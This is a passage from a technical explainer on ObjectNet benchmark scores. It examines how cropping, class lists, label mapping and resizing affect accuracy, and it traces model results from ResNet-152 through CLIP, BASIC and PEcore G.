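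Zooming did not help CLIP. Averaging over zoomed-in versions cut its accuracy from 66.32% to 58.10%. Enlarging the centre of the image also hurt CLIP, although it helped the ImageNet-trained models. CLIP's best result, 66.87%, came from ten standard crops and was only 0.55 points above the original 66.32%.

Taesiri and colleagues suggested two explanations for this, but their experiments don't separate them. CLIP may already ignore most of the clutter, so removing it doesn't help. Or it may rely on the surroundings, because it learned from whole web pictures rather than tight cut-outs. Running CLIP on Borji's boxes, with varying amounts of background around each object, would test this directly, but no one appears to have published such a test. The more recent crops by Volkov and colleagues are of ImageNet photographs, not ObjectNet ones.

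### The photographs that no crop rescues

Taesiri and colleagues used the remaining failures to build a new test set, ImageNet-Hard. They gathered the images that CLIP got wrong in all 324 versions from ObjectNet, ImageNet and several related datasets, and added distorted copies of ImageNet photographs that CLIP also got wrong in every version. If ObjectNet's share came from the 18,574 images in the shared classes, CLIP's 93.13% implies that about 1,280 of them qualified before cleaning. Random guessing would rarely miss 324 times, so CLIP's errors on these images are systematic.

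The first collection had 13,925 images. The team removed broken pictures, asked students to check more than 3,000 doubtful labels, and dropped overlapping classes, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses". That left 10,980 images, and the team estimated that 14.7% of the labels were still faulty.

CLIP scored 1.86% on the resulting set because the set consists of CLIP's own failures. None of the 68 models from OpenCLIP, an open-source family trained in much the same way, reached 16%. The best score was 39.00%, by EfficientNet-L2, a classifier that takes images 800 pixels wide and scores 88.40% on ImageNet. Models with higher input resolution generally did better, which is consistent with small objects losing too much detail in a 224-pixel image. But the set is probably also easier for models unlike CLIP, since models with similar training tend to make similar mistakes.

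A language model compared each of EfficientNet-L2's remaining wrong answers with the correct label and judged 60.6% of the pairs to be unrelated, such as a llama and a plectrum. This figure combines all the source datasets, so it doesn't show how EfficientNet-L2 did on the ObjectNet photographs alone.

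## How do the class list, label mapping and image resizing change the score?

Besides cropping the photographs, testers can affect a model's score by choosing which answers it may give and which count as correct. A shorter list of possible answers can raise an ObjectNet score by roughly 10 points, and better class names can raise it by about 2. Researchers rarely describe all of these choices, so part of the difference between two teams' scores may come from how they tested the models.

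### Which ImageNet answers count as correct?

Scoring an ImageNet classifier on ObjectNet requires a label mapping, which lists the ImageNet classes that count as correct for each ObjectNet class. The mapping is often easy to make. For example, ObjectNet's "Bottle cap" matches ImageNet's "bottlecap", and "Binder (closed)" matches "binder, ring-binder".

Bicycles are harder to map because ObjectNet has one class for them, while ImageNet has one for tandems and another for mountain bikes but none for ordinary town bikes. The tester can accept either ImageNet class as correct, but neither exactly describes a town bike.

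Plates have the opposite problem, because the same name has different meanings in the two datasets. ImageNet took its classes from WordNet, a database of English word senses, and its "plate" is a main course served on a plate, while ObjectNet's plates are crockery. ResNet-152 got fewer than 5% of ObjectNet's plates right in 2019, and this mismatch may explain much of that. If so, those errors have little to do with rotation, viewpoint or background.

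If several ImageNet classes match one ObjectNet class, the tester also has to combine their scores. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) compared 204 ImageNet models on ObjectNet and other test sets. According to Radford and colleagues, the paper used max-pooling, which gives the combined class the highest score among its members. This has the same effect as accepting any matching class as correct.

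A tester could also add up the members' probabilities, which can change the answer. Suppose a model shown a photograph of a bicycle assigns 35% to "umbrella", 25% to "mountain bike" and 20% to "tandem". Max-pooling gives the bicycle class 25%, so the prediction is "umbrella", while adding gives it 45%, so the prediction is "bicycle".

ObjectNet's classes match ImageNet's far better than some other test sets' classes do. One of those test sets has a "person" class, which ImageNet lacks, so a model gets credit there for answering "baseball player", "bridegroom" or "scuba diver".

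### How can the same output be both wrong and right?

The second choice is which classes the model can pick from. The tester can let an ImageNet classifier choose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes, or keep only its scores for the 113 classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet.

Consider a made-up photograph of a teapot lying in a washroom sink. ImageNet has a class for washbasins but ObjectNet does not.

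| Class | Probability among 1,000 classes | Probability among the overlap classes |
|---|---|---|
| Washbasin (ImageNet only) | 40% | removed |
| Teapot | 30% | 60% |
| Pitcher | 12% | 24% |
| All other overlap classes | 8% | 16% |
| All other ImageNet classes | 10% | removed |

The model wrongly labels the photograph "washbasin" when it chooses among 1,000 classes. Limiting the model to the overlap classes changes its answer for the same photograph to "teapot", which is correct.

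The usual way to do this is to drop the unwanted classes before converting raw scores into probabilities. If z_k is the raw score for class k and S is the set of candidate classes, then

p(k) = exp(z_k) / Σ_{j in S} exp(z_j).

*Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (2022) uses this procedure for ImageNet-A and ImageNet-O, two other test sets that each cover only 200 ImageNet classes. A smaller S reduces the sum, which raises the probability of every remaining class but doesn't change their order.

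With the same label mapping, accuracy among 113 classes is at least as high as accuracy among 1,000. If "teapot" scores highest among all 1,000 classes, it also scores highest in any shorter list that includes it.

Either list can be justified. "Washbasin" is a reasonable answer for a picture that contains one, and the shorter list stops top-1 accuracy from penalising it. But the shorter list also gives the model information that a system in ordinary use wouldn't have, namely that the answer is one of 113 household objects. Using the same list on both datasets matters most for measuring a drop.

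### What happens with all 313 classes?

The clearest measurement of how much a longer class list lowers the score comes from zero-shot models like CLIP, which can also choose among all 313 ObjectNet classes. *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for both lists. It tests the paper's own model, PEcore G from Meta, alongside SigLIP 2 g-opt from Google and InternVL-C, an older and weaker model. The last column, calculated from these scores, gives the number of right answers for each wrong one.

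| Model | 113 classes | 313 classes | Difference | Right answers per wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEcore G | 88.2% | 79.0% | 9.2 points | 7.5, falling to 3.8 |
| SigLIP 2 g-opt | 88.0% | 78.1% | 9.9 points | 7.3, falling to 3.6 |
| InternVL-C | 80.6% | 67.2% | 13.4 points | 4.2, falling to 2.0 |

The two stronger models lose fewer points. An extra class can only make a right answer wrong if it scores higher than the correct class, and a stronger model usually scores the correct class further ahead of the others. If a model scores "plate" only slightly above the next class, adding "paper plates" to the list may change its answer.

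However, the stronger models don't seem to cope better with the longer list in relative terms. The ratio of right to wrong answers roughly halves for all three models, which lowers the score by 9 points for a model that starts with few errors and by 13 for one that starts with more. With only three models this could be a coincidence, but it suggests that the longer list makes the test harder by about the same amount for each, and that the difference in points lost mostly reflects their starting scores.

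Testing all 313 classes lengthens the class list, but it presumably also adds the other 31,426 photographs, which show the 200 classes that ImageNet lacks. Some of these classes may be harder to tell apart whatever list is used. ObjectNet has separate classes for table knives, bread knives, butcher's knives and letter openers, and for men's and women's dress shoes. Isolating the effect of the list would require testing only the photographs of the 113 overlap classes and adding the 200 extra names to the list.

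### Which list did each team use?

Barbu and colleagues tested their six models on the overlap classes but don't say how many answers the models could choose from. They found the overlap classes slightly harder than the average ImageNet class. With only 113 answers to choose from, the models' accuracy on those ImageNet photographs should have been well above average. So the models probably chose among all 1,000 answers on ImageNet, and presumably did the same on ObjectNet.

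Taori and colleagues compared ObjectNet accuracy with accuracy on ImageNet photographs of the same 113 classes. It is unclear whether they also limited the models' possible answers to those classes.

Radford and colleagues scored CLIP in two ways. In the first, they used the same ImageNet class names for every test set and pooled the predictions where necessary. In the second, they wrote new sentences from each test set's own class names. For ObjectNet that probably means 113 candidates, though they don't give the number.

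Two Google projects from 2021 followed CLIP's general approach. In *LiT*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2021) froze an already trained image encoder and trained only a text encoder to match it. They reused CLIP's ImageNet class names and its 80 phrasings, but the paper doesn't make clear which candidate classes they used for ObjectNet. In *Combined Scaling for Zero-shot Transfer Learning*, Pham, Dai and colleagues (2021) built BASIC, a larger model trained in much the same way as CLIP. They list ObjectNet as having 18,574 test images and 1,000 classes. The image count shows that they tested only on images from the overlap classes. The 1,000 is weaker evidence of how many classes the model chose from, because they give the same number for ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, which have 200 classes each.

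Many later ObjectNet scores come from evaluations of the OpenCLIP models. OpenCLIP's *Benchmark Results* includes ObjectNet among its 38 test sets, and the best score on it is 83.6%. The documentation recommends running the tests with a program called CLIP_benchmark, but doesn't list the candidate classes for ObjectNet.

| Test | Candidate classes on ObjectNet | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Barbu and colleagues | Probably 1,000 | Overlap classes came out harder than average on ImageNet |
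| Taori and colleagues | Unclear | Same 113 classes on both datasets, max-pooling |
| Radford and colleagues, ObjectNet names | Probably 113 | New sentences written from the test set's own names |
| Zhai and colleagues | Unclear | CLIP's class names and phrasings |
| Pham and colleagues | Possibly 1,000 | Listed as 1,000, but so are two 200-class test sets |
| OpenCLIP | Unclear | Documentation gives only the score |
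| Bolya and colleagues | 113 and 313 | Separate scores for each |

### How much of the original drop comes from the marking?

No one appears to have published a measurement of how these choices change the score. The closest evidence is two scores for ResNet-50. Zhai and colleagues list it at 26.5% on ObjectNet, while Taesiri and colleagues, who apparently used 113 candidate classes, measured 36.18%. Their ImageNet scores are almost identical, at 75.8% and 75.75%.

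The length of the class list is the most obvious explanation for the 10-point difference on ObjectNet, although image processing may contribute and the two teams may have used separately trained copies of the network. The lower figure fits the 2019 results better. ResNet-152, which is deeper and should do a little better than ResNet-50, scored 29% there, so a ResNet-50 score 7 points higher probably came from an easier test.

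A shorter class list makes ImageNet easier as well as ObjectNet, so the ten-point gain on ObjectNet, about a quarter of the original drop, should not be subtracted from that drop. Going from 26.5% to 36.18% multiplies the ratio of right to wrong answers by about 1.57. If ResNet-50 scored 73% on ImageNet photographs of the overlap classes when choosing among 1,000 classes, and the shorter list improved its ratio there by the same factor, its ImageNet accuracy would rise to about 81%. The gap between the datasets would then shrink only from 46.5 points to about 45.

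This estimate depends heavily on the factor being the same for both datasets. ObjectNet photographs often show things besides the labelled object, so the shorter list may remove more plausible wrong answers there than on ImageNet, which would shrink the gap further. Still, the calculation shows that comparing an ObjectNet score among 113 classes with an ImageNet score among 1,000 can make the drop look up to 10 points smaller than it is.

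A proper measurement would take little work. A tester could run one 2019 model over both sets of photographs, save all 1,000 class scores for each image, and calculate accuracy once with each class list. The tester could also use the saved scores to compare label mappings, including one without doubtful matches such as "plate".

### Do the class names matter?

For CLIP and similar models, the wording of the class names affects the score. Radford and colleagues found that CLIP scored 2.3 points higher on ObjectNet with the dataset's own class names than with ImageNet's names and pooled predictions. They thought this was curious, because ObjectNet's makers had chosen classes that overlap closely with ImageNet's. Across all seven of their test sets, the average gain in robustness was 5 points, but it came mostly from a few sets whose classes match ImageNet's poorly.

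The 2.3-point gain may not come from wording alone. The new sentences also replace the label mapping, since one sentence about a bicycle can cover both the tandem and the mountain bike. If the first method used 1,000 candidates and the second used 113, the shorter list helped too. But the small gain suggests the list wasn't cut that much, since such a cut should have added more, judging by the ResNet-50 comparison. Either way, 2.3 points is only about a twentieth of the original drop, so better names can't explain much of CLIP's lead over the models of 2019.

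Wording alone could plausibly produce an effect of this size. In *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2025) tested SigLIP 2 on ImageNet with different sets of class names, without putting the names in a sentence. Accuracy was 81.08% with the original WordNet names, 83.48% with the names OpenAI wrote for CLIP, and 83.38% with a further revision of OpenAI's names. So replacing dictionary-style names helps, but revising the replacements further may add little.

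The wording around the class name mattered about as much. The best single phrasing, "itap of a [class name]" ("itap" is short for "I took a picture"), scored 84.53%, while one about origami scored 79.94%. Averaging the standard seven phrasings gave about 85%, better than any of them alone. These results are for ImageNet, and nobody seems to have repeated the full comparison on ObjectNet.

ObjectNet's class names were written for people who had to find each object at home. Some include hints, such as "Weight (exercise)" and "Nut for a screw", but others are ambiguous, including "Nail", "Match" and "Walker". A worker looking for a match in the kitchen is unlikely to think of a sports match, but a text encoder receives only the sentence "A photo of a match." without that context. Using the names unchanged may therefore reduce accuracy on classes like these.

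### How does a phone photograph become a square?

Most classifiers take a small square image, but phone photographs are oblong, and ObjectNet's come in several shapes. For example, a photograph of 1,600 by 1,200 pixels, with a mug 300 pixels across, may have to fit a model that takes squares of 224 pixels. There are three common ways to make it fit.

- Centre cropping shrinks the shorter side to 256 pixels and cuts out the central 224-pixel square. The mug keeps its shape and ends up 64 pixels wide, but the crop discards about 43% of the photograph. A mug near the edge may disappear.
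- Squashing forces the whole photograph into the square. Nothing is lost from the scene, but the mug becomes 42 pixels wide and 56 high, so it looks narrower than it is.
- Padding shrinks the whole photograph evenly and fills the rest of the square with a plain colour. The mug keeps its shape but is only 42 pixels across.

Centre cropping suits ObjectNet fairly well because most of its objects are near the middle, and cropping makes them fill more of the image. But longer photographs lose more of their area, and one with a 16:9 aspect ratio keeps only 43%.

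Zhai and colleagues used the first two methods on different models. They squashed test images to 224 pixels for the models they trained on public data. For those trained on Google's private data, they resized each image and then took a central crop, ending at 288 pixels for ObjectNet. The private-data model scored 82.5%, against 54.5% for the public-data model, but it was also larger and had far more training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of resizing. Neither they nor Pham and colleagues report ObjectNet scores for the same model under two resizing methods.

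The best resizing method probably depends on the model. Zooming in helped ImageNet-trained networks and hurt CLIP, so a centre crop might favour those networks and keeping the whole scene might favour CLIP. A fair comparison would give each model the processing it was designed for, but scores could still differ by a point or two between teams. That alone makes BASIC's 82.3% and LiT's 82.5% too close to rank. Sampling error on 18,574 photographs is also about 0.3 points for each score, which is larger than the 0.2-point gap between them.

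The red border matters less, but its effect depends on the resizing method. The tester should trim it from the original file before resizing, because shrinking reduces it to a fraction of a pixel and blends it into the edge of the photograph as a reddish tint that is harder to remove cleanly. Centre cropping usually removes the tint, so a tester who forgets the border may never notice. Squashing keeps the tint on all four sides, and padding leaves a faint red line between the photograph and the plain filling. No one appears to have measured how much the leftover border lowers accuracy.

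## What have CLIP, ALIGN, BASIC and later models scored?

On the 113 classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, published accuracy rose from 29% for ResNet-152 in 2019 to about 72% for CLIP and ALIGN in early 2021, 82.3% for BASIC, and 88.2% for Meta's PEcore G in April 2025. Measured against the 95% reported for people, BASIC closed about 81% of ResNet-152's gap and PEcore G about 90%. Both shares are approximate because the ResNet-152 and human scores are only roughly known. PEcore G scores higher on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, but this doesn't show that the gap has closed, because the two tests use class lists of very different lengths.

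### The scores in order of date

The table lists top-1 accuracy on ObjectNet photographs of the overlap classes. The ImageNet column covers all 1,000 classes. Encoder size counts only the image encoder's parameters. Training data means image-text pairs, except for BiT, which was trained on labelled images. The figures for CLIP, ALIGN and BASIC come mainly from Pham and colleagues, and those for CoCa and the models after it from Bolya and colleagues. A dash marks a figure missing from both comparisons.

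| Model | Year | Encoder size | Training data | Image width in pixels | Candidate classes | ObjectNet | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT, largest | 2019 | – | 300 million | 480 | Unclear | 58.7% | 87.5% |
| CLIP, largest | 2021 | 0.3 billion | 400 million | 336 | Probably 113 | 72.3% | 76.2% |
| ALIGN | 2021 | Under 0.8 billion | 1.8 billion | – | Unclear | 72.2% | 76.4% |
| BASIC | 2021 | 2.4 billion | 6.6 billion | 224 | Possibly 1,000 | 82.3% | 85.7% |
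| LiT | 2021 | – | – | 288 | Unclear | 82.5% | – |
| CoCa | 2022 | 1.0 billion | 4.8 billion | 576 | Unclear | 82.7% | 86.3% |
| LiT-22B | 2023 | 21.7 billion | 15 billion | 224 | Unclear | 87.6% | 85.9% |
| InternVL-C | 2023 | 5.5 billion | 5 billion | 224 | 113 | 80.6% | 83.2% |
| EVA-CLIP-18B | 2024 | 17.5 billion | 2 billion | 224 | Probably 113 | 82.2% | 83.8% |
| EVA-CLIP-18B, larger images | 2024 | 17.5 billion | 2 billion | 336 | Probably 113 | 83.6% | 83.9% |
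| SigLIP 2 g-opt | 2025 | 1.1 billion | 10 billion | 384 | 113 | 88.0% | 85.0% |
| PEcore L | 2025 | 0.3 billion | 5.4 billion | 336 | 113 | 84.7% | 83.5% |
| PEcore G | 2025 | 1.9 billion | 5.4 billion | 448 | 113 | 88.2% | 85.4% |

The later rows are easier to compare with one another than with the earlier ones. Bolya and colleagues removed the red border, scored each model with both centre cropping and squashing, and kept the higher result. This is slightly generous, since a real user would have to pick a method in advance, but it keeps a tester's wrong choice from lowering a model's score. They could reproduce most published figures this way and kept the published figure when they could not. BASIC, CoCa and LiT-22B are private Google models, so their figures presumably come from their own papers, with whatever class list each team used.

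Differences of a few tenths of a point mean little. PEcore G leads SigLIP 2 by 0.2 points, or about 37 of 18,574 photographs, which is within sampling error. It leads LiT-22B by 0.6 points, or about 110 photographs, and an unknown difference in class lists could easily change a score by more than that.

### How good were the large classifiers before CLIP?

Ordinary classifiers had already improved a great deal before CLIP appeared, though people often compare CLIP with the six models of 2019. The largest BiT model scored 58.7% on full ObjectNet photographs, twice ResNet-152's score. It was first trained on JFT, a private Google collection whose labels are noisy because nobody checked them individually. That version of JFT has 18,291 classes, according to Radford and colleagues, compared with ImageNet's 1,000. The model was then trained on ImageNet so that it could answer with ImageNet's classes.

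CLIP scores about 43 points higher than ResNet-152, but only about 14 points higher than BiT. BiT, which was trained without captions, accounts for most of the first 30 points of the gain over ResNet-152.

Noisy Student was the other well-known large classifier of the period. A "teacher" network trained on ImageNet labelled a huge collection of unlabelled images, and a larger "student" network was then trained on both sets with distorted inputs. The final student, an EfficientNet-L2, scored 88.4% on ImageNet. Radford and colleagues reported that its training took the equivalent of 33 years on a single core of one of Google's specialised chips.

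Noisy Student is missing from the table because Pham and colleagues don't list an ObjectNet score for it. They do compare it with newer models on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, cartoons and sculptures of ImageNet classes, where it scored 74.9% and CLIP scored 88.9%. Noisy Student is probably the same network that scored highest on ImageNet-Hard, with 39%, because both are EfficientNet-L2 networks with 88.4% accuracy on ImageNet.

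### How did CLIP and ALIGN reach 72%?

OpenAI built CLIP's training set by searching the web for images whose text contained one of 500,000 queries, and took up to 20,000 image-text pairs per query to keep any one subject from dominating. Most of the queries were common words, word pairs and article titles from the English Wikipedia, and OpenAI added every WordNet entry not already on the list. CLIP never trained on labelled examples from ObjectNet or ImageNet, but OpenAI presumably searched by name for all 113 classes the two datasets share, because ImageNet took its classes from WordNet.

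OpenAI trained eight CLIP models from scratch, each for 32 passes through 400 million image-caption pairs. It had first tried training a model to write each image's caption, but this took three times as long to learn ImageNet's classes as a simpler method that predicted which words the caption contained. CLIP instead learns to match images with whole captions, which was about four times more efficient than predicting the words. Nearly every later model in the table uses some form of this matching.

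The largest CLIP model, which takes images 336 pixels wide, scored 72.3% on ObjectNet. Taesiri and colleagues measured 66.32% for the 224-pixel version of the same network. Resolution probably explains part of the six-point gap. When Bolya and colleagues raised the final training resolution of a similar network from 224 to 336 pixels, ObjectNet accuracy rose by 1.3 points. The rest of the gap may come from differences in class names, phrasings and label mapping. The lower score is the better one to compare with other results from Taesiri and colleagues.

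Google's ALIGN followed within weeks. *Scaling Up Visual and Vision-Language Representation Learning With Noisy Text Supervision* (2021) describes training it on 1.8 billion images paired with the descriptive text that web pages attach to them. The data collection was simpler than CLIP's, with only light filtering, mostly by how often texts and images recur. ALIGN's image encoder was an EfficientNet-L2, the same kind of network as Noisy Student, and its text encoder was a version of the language model BERT. Google trained ALIGN with the same matching method as CLIP and tested it with CLIP's phrasings.

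ALIGN's paper compares it with CLIP on ImageNet, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-V2, but not on ObjectNet. ALIGN's 72.2% on ObjectNet comes from Pham and colleagues, three of whom had also worked on ALIGN. ALIGN and CLIP scored 0.1 points apart on ObjectNet and 0.2 points apart on ImageNet, although ALIGN had more than four times as many training pairs.

### Did BASIC score 82.3% or 78.9%?

BASIC combined more data, a larger model and a larger batch. Its 6.6 billion training pairs come from ALIGN's data and about 5 billion images from an expanded JFT. JFT has labels rather than captions, so Pham and colleagues joined each image's labels into a text of the form "{class 1} and {class 2}".

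BASIC was trained in three stages. The image encoder first learned to classify JFT's images into 29,000 classes. It was then frozen while the text encoder was trained to match it, and finally both encoders were trained together. The first stage took about 6,900 of the 8,700 core-days of computing time. BASIC is therefore partly a very large supervised classifier, even though it is tested the same way as CLIP.

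Pham and colleagues call this procedure "zero-shot transfer" to distinguish it from the "zero-shot learning" of older research, which meant recognising classes absent from the training data.

Before training, they also removed every image whose structural similarity to any test image was 0.5 or more, on a scale where identical images score 1. This should catch most copies of ObjectNet photographs, even any posted without the red border, though it may miss heavily cropped ones.

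BASIC's ObjectNet score is uncertain because its paper reports two different gains over CLIP. The main results give BASIC 82.3%, which is 10 points above CLIP, but an appendix gives a gain of only 6.6 points and offers reasons why it was so small. The smaller gain would put BASIC at 78.8 or 78.9%.

The BASIC paper's introduction gives the model's average over the robustness tests as 83.7%, while the results table gives 84.3%. The table's average covers ImageNet and the five other test sets, and it falls to 83.75% if the ObjectNet score of 82.3% is replaced with 78.8%. The team therefore most likely first measured about 78.9% on ObjectNet, later replaced it with 82.3%, and left some of the older text in place.

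If the model did not change, the 3.4-point gain from 78.9% to 82.3% must have come from different test settings. According to the appendix, the team had reused ImageNet's class names and phrasings for ObjectNet, and expected names written for ObjectNet to do better. Changing the names raised CLIP's score by 2.3 points, so this could account for much of the gain, and a shorter list of candidate classes could account for the rest. If so, 82.3% is probably the better figure to compare with later models that used ObjectNet's own names, and 78.9% with tests that used ImageNet's.

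### What did Google's later models add?

LiT's training matches BASIC's first two stages but omits the third, since Zhai and colleagues kept the image encoder frozen throughout. Their best model scored 82.5% on ObjectNet, the same as BASIC's revised figure.

CoCa, from 2022, was trained to match images with captions, as CLIP was, while a second part of the network learned to write the captions. It scored 82.7%, nearly the same as BASIC, but it used images 576 pixels wide, which show more detail than the 224-pixel images BASIC used.

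The next large rise came in 2023, when Google applied the LiT method to an image encoder with 21.7 billion parameters, nine times as many as BASIC's. This model, LiT-22B, scored 87.6% on ObjectNet with images only 224 pixels wide. It beat BASIC by 5.3 points on ObjectNet but by 0.2 points on ImageNet, where it scored 85.9%.

The same pattern holds for the rest of the table. Since BASIC, the best ImageNet scores have stayed between 85% and 86.3%, while ObjectNet scores have risen from about 82% to 88%. ImageNet scores may have little room left to improve, because many of the dataset's photographs have more than one valid label.

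### How did public models catch up?

The best private models learned from JFT or WebLI, Google datasets that outsiders can't use. Teams elsewhere first tried to compensate with larger models. The image encoder has 5.5 billion parameters in InternVL-C (2023) and 17.5 billion in EVA-CLIP-18B (2024). EVA-CLIP-18B learned by matching images with captions, like CLIP, from a fairly small set of 2 billion pairs. It scored 82.2% with 224-pixel images and 83.6% with 336-pixel ones, about the same as BASIC, with about seven times as many parameters.

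SigLIP 2, which Google trained on WebLI and released publicly in 2025, did much better with a far smaller encoder. Its largest version, g-opt, scored 88.0% with 1.1 billion parameters in its image encoder. CLIP is trained to pick the matching caption for each image from all the captions in a batch, whereas the original SigLIP was trained to judge separately whether each image and caption match. SigLIP 2 was also trained to write captions and to represent what is where in an image.

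PEcore G came out two months later. Bolya and colleagues trained it on 5.4 billion public image-text pairs, using each pair about 16 times for a total of 86 billion samples. They began with images 98 pixels wide, which take little compute to process, and increased the width in steps to 448 pixels. Each batch held 131,072 pairs, four times as many as CLIP's.

The team then trained the model briefly on 22 million videos. It took eight frames from each video, averaged their vectors and matched the result with a caption written by other AI models. ObjectNet accuracy rose from 87.1% to 88.2% after this stage. A video shows an object from several angles under a single description, which may help the model recognize objects in unusual positions, such as a chair on its back.

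The smaller PEcore L gives the cleanest comparison with CLIP. Its image encoder has the same depth, width and input resolution as the largest CLIP model's, but it scored 84.7%, 12.4 points higher. It was trained partly to copy the outputs of the larger PEcore G, so it benefited indirectly from a much bigger network. Even so, it makes roughly 45% fewer errors than the CLIP model while using about the same amount of computation per image.

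### Has a newer model passed 88.2%?

No higher ObjectNet score seems to have appeared since April 2025, but this is weak evidence that no model could beat it, because researchers building newer encoders often care more about other tasks, such as outlining objects and estimating depth. *TIPSv2*, by Cao, Chen and colleagues, summarises the results of four Google DeepMind encoders on seven tests of this kind, which do not include ObjectNet.

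TIPSv2 and PEcore G can be compared indirectly with a nearest-neighbour test on ImageNet, which turns images into vectors and gives each new image the label of the closest training images. The largest TIPSv2 model scored 83.7%, while Bolya and colleagues report 86.8% for PEcore G. The two teams may have set up the test differently, and TIPSv2's encoder is smaller, but these scores don't suggest that TIPSv2 would do better on ObjectNet.

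Other recent encoders are harder to compare with PEcore G. DINOv3 learns from images alone, so it can't match a photograph to a class name until someone adds a text encoder or trains a classifier on its outputs. A score from a classifier trained on ImageNet would measure something different from PEcore G's zero-shot score. MetaCLIP 2 would be a fairer comparison because it learns from image-text pairs. Its ObjectNet accuracy under the same settings would be useful to know, since PEcore G's training data was selected with the original MetaCLIP method.

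Chat models that accept images are also hard to score because they reply in words. A tester could list all 113 class names in the question, which would make the test similar to the zero-shot one. Or the tester could ask an open question and then decide which replies to accept, for example whether "coffee cup" is correct for a mug. The second method would also need a new baseline, because no earlier ObjectNet score used open answers.

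### How much of the distance to people have these models recovered?

The recovered share puts a model's gain in proportion to how far there was to go. If A is the model's ObjectNet accuracy, B the accuracy of a 2019 baseline, and R a reference level that counts as full recovery, then

recovered share = (A − B) / (R − B).

With ResNet-152's 29% as the baseline and the human 95% as the reference, the results for BASIC and PEcore G are

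(82.3 − 29) / (95 − 29) = 53.3 / 66 ≈ 81%

(88.2 − 29) / (95 − 29) = 59.2 / 66 ≈ 90%.

By the same calculation, CLIP recovered 66% of the drop. BASIC would have recovered 76% if its accuracy were 78.9%, as the older part of its paper implies.

ResNet-152's 29% is a questionable baseline because it probably comes from a test with 1,000 candidate classes, while PEcore G chose among 113. A shorter list multiplied ResNet-50's ratio of right to wrong answers by about 1.57, and the same factor would raise ResNet-152 from 29% to about 39%. That estimate is rough, but it is closer to a like-for-like baseline. BiT, a large classifier that predates CLIP, gives a stricter baseline of 58.7%.

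The 95% reference for human accuracy is also uncertain, because people limited to one answer per photograph, as models are, might score closer to 90%. Someone who cares about errors in practice could fairly use 100% instead.

| Baseline | Reference | CLIP | BASIC | PEcore G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, 29% | People, 95% | 66% | 81% | 90% |
| ResNet-152 with 113 classes, about 39% | People, 95% | 59% | 77% | 88% |
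| BiT, 58.7% | People, 95% | 37% | 65% | 81% |
| ResNet-152, 29% | People if they score only 90% | 71% | 87% | 97% |
| ResNet-152, 29% | No errors, 100% | 61% | 75% | 83% |
| ResNet-152, 29% | ResNet-152's own ImageNet accuracy, up to 74% | 96% | 118% | 132% |

For the strongest models, the estimate depends much more on the reference than on the baseline. Raising the baseline by one point lowers PEcore G's share by about 0.2 points, while raising the reference by one point lowers it by about 1.3. PEcore G already scores close to the reference, so a small change in the reference is large relative to the remaining gap. Better data on people, tested with one answer per photograph and the same 113 names, would therefore improve the estimate more than rerunning ResNet-152.

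The last row takes the original drop literally. ResNet-152 lost at most 45 points between ImageNet and ObjectNet, and PEcore G has gained 59, a share of 132%. A real recovery can't exceed 100%. This figure does because newer models have also become better at recognising objects in general, including those in ImageNet, and the calculation counts all of that improvement as recovery. Claims that a model has "closed the gap" sometimes rest on this kind of comparison between a new model's ObjectNet score and an old model's ImageNet score.

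The share of the drop recovered rose from 81% with BASIC to 90% with PEcore G, which understates the progress between them. BASIC got about 3,290 of the 18,574 photographs wrong and PEcore G about 2,190, a third fewer. The step from CLIP to BASIC cut errors by 36%.

### Why is 88.2% on ObjectNet not better than 85.4% on ImageNet?

PEcore G's ObjectNet accuracy is 2.8 points higher than its ImageNet accuracy. LiT-22B and SigLIP 2 also score higher on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, while every model in the table up to 2022 scored lower. These results don't necessarily mean that the 2019 drop has vanished or reversed.

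PEcore G had to choose among 1,000 classes on ImageNet but only 113 on ObjectNet. The ImageNet classes include more than a hundred dog breeds, many of them hard to tell apart, while ObjectNet has none. A fair comparison would use PEcore G's accuracy on ImageNet photographs of the same 113 classes, with only those classes as possible answers. Bolya and colleagues report ImageNet accuracy only for all 1,000 classes. Taori and colleagues compared the two datasets on matching classes, but their models date from 2020 or earlier.

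Earlier results allow a rough estimate of the missing figure. PEcore G classifies 5.8 ImageNet photographs correctly for each one it gets wrong. Multiplying that ratio by 1.57, as for ResNet-152 above, gives an accuracy of about 90%. Multiplying it by two, the effect of cutting ObjectNet's list from 313 classes to 113, gives about 92%. These estimates are 2 to 4 points above the model's 88.2% on ObjectNet.

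The guess could be too high or too low. The overlap classes were slightly harder than the average ImageNet class for the 2019 models, which would lower the ImageNet figure. A list without dog breeds might help more on ImageNet than on ObjectNet, which would raise it. PEcore G probably still does a little worse on ObjectNet's photographs than on ImageNet's, but the difference is a small fraction of the 40 to 45 points that the 2019 models lost.

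Comparing ImageNet and ObjectNet scores is more useful within one family of models, since all its members are evaluated on the same two tests. The smallest PEcore model, with 0.1 billion parameters, scored 78.4% on ImageNet and 71.9% on ObjectNet, a gap of 6.5 points. PEcore L scored 1.2 points higher on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, and PEcore G scored 2.8 points higher. ObjectNet's shorter class list can't explain this shift of more than 9 points, because each test's class list was the same for all three models. The larger models, which also used larger input images, improved much more on ObjectNet than on ImageNet.

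## Are these models more robust, or only more accurate?

By the usual measure, CLIP is far more robust than earlier classifiers, since it scores about 40 points higher on ObjectNet than a ResNet with the same ImageNet accuracy. Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet removes a good part of that advantage. Some researchers also object that the measure overstates the robustness of models like CLIP because it compares them by their accuracy on ImageNet, which they never trained on. This objection affects how to explain CLIP's lead, but it doesn't change the ObjectNet score.

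### The line that ordinary classifiers follow

A model that is better at recognising objects in general should do better on ObjectNet too, so a high score doesn't by itself show that the model copes well with unusual photographs. Taori and colleagues separated the two by plotting each model's accuracy on a shifted test set, meaning one whose images come from a different source or process, against its accuracy on ImageNet photographs of the same classes. The points fell close to a straight line once both accuracies were on a logit scale:

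logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)).

The logit of a model's accuracy is the natural logarithm of its ratio of right to wrong answers. A model with 75% accuracy gets three right for each one wrong, so its logit is ln 3, or about 1.10. The logit scale makes sense because accuracy can't exceed 100%, and going from 89% to 99% is much harder than going from 50% to 60%.

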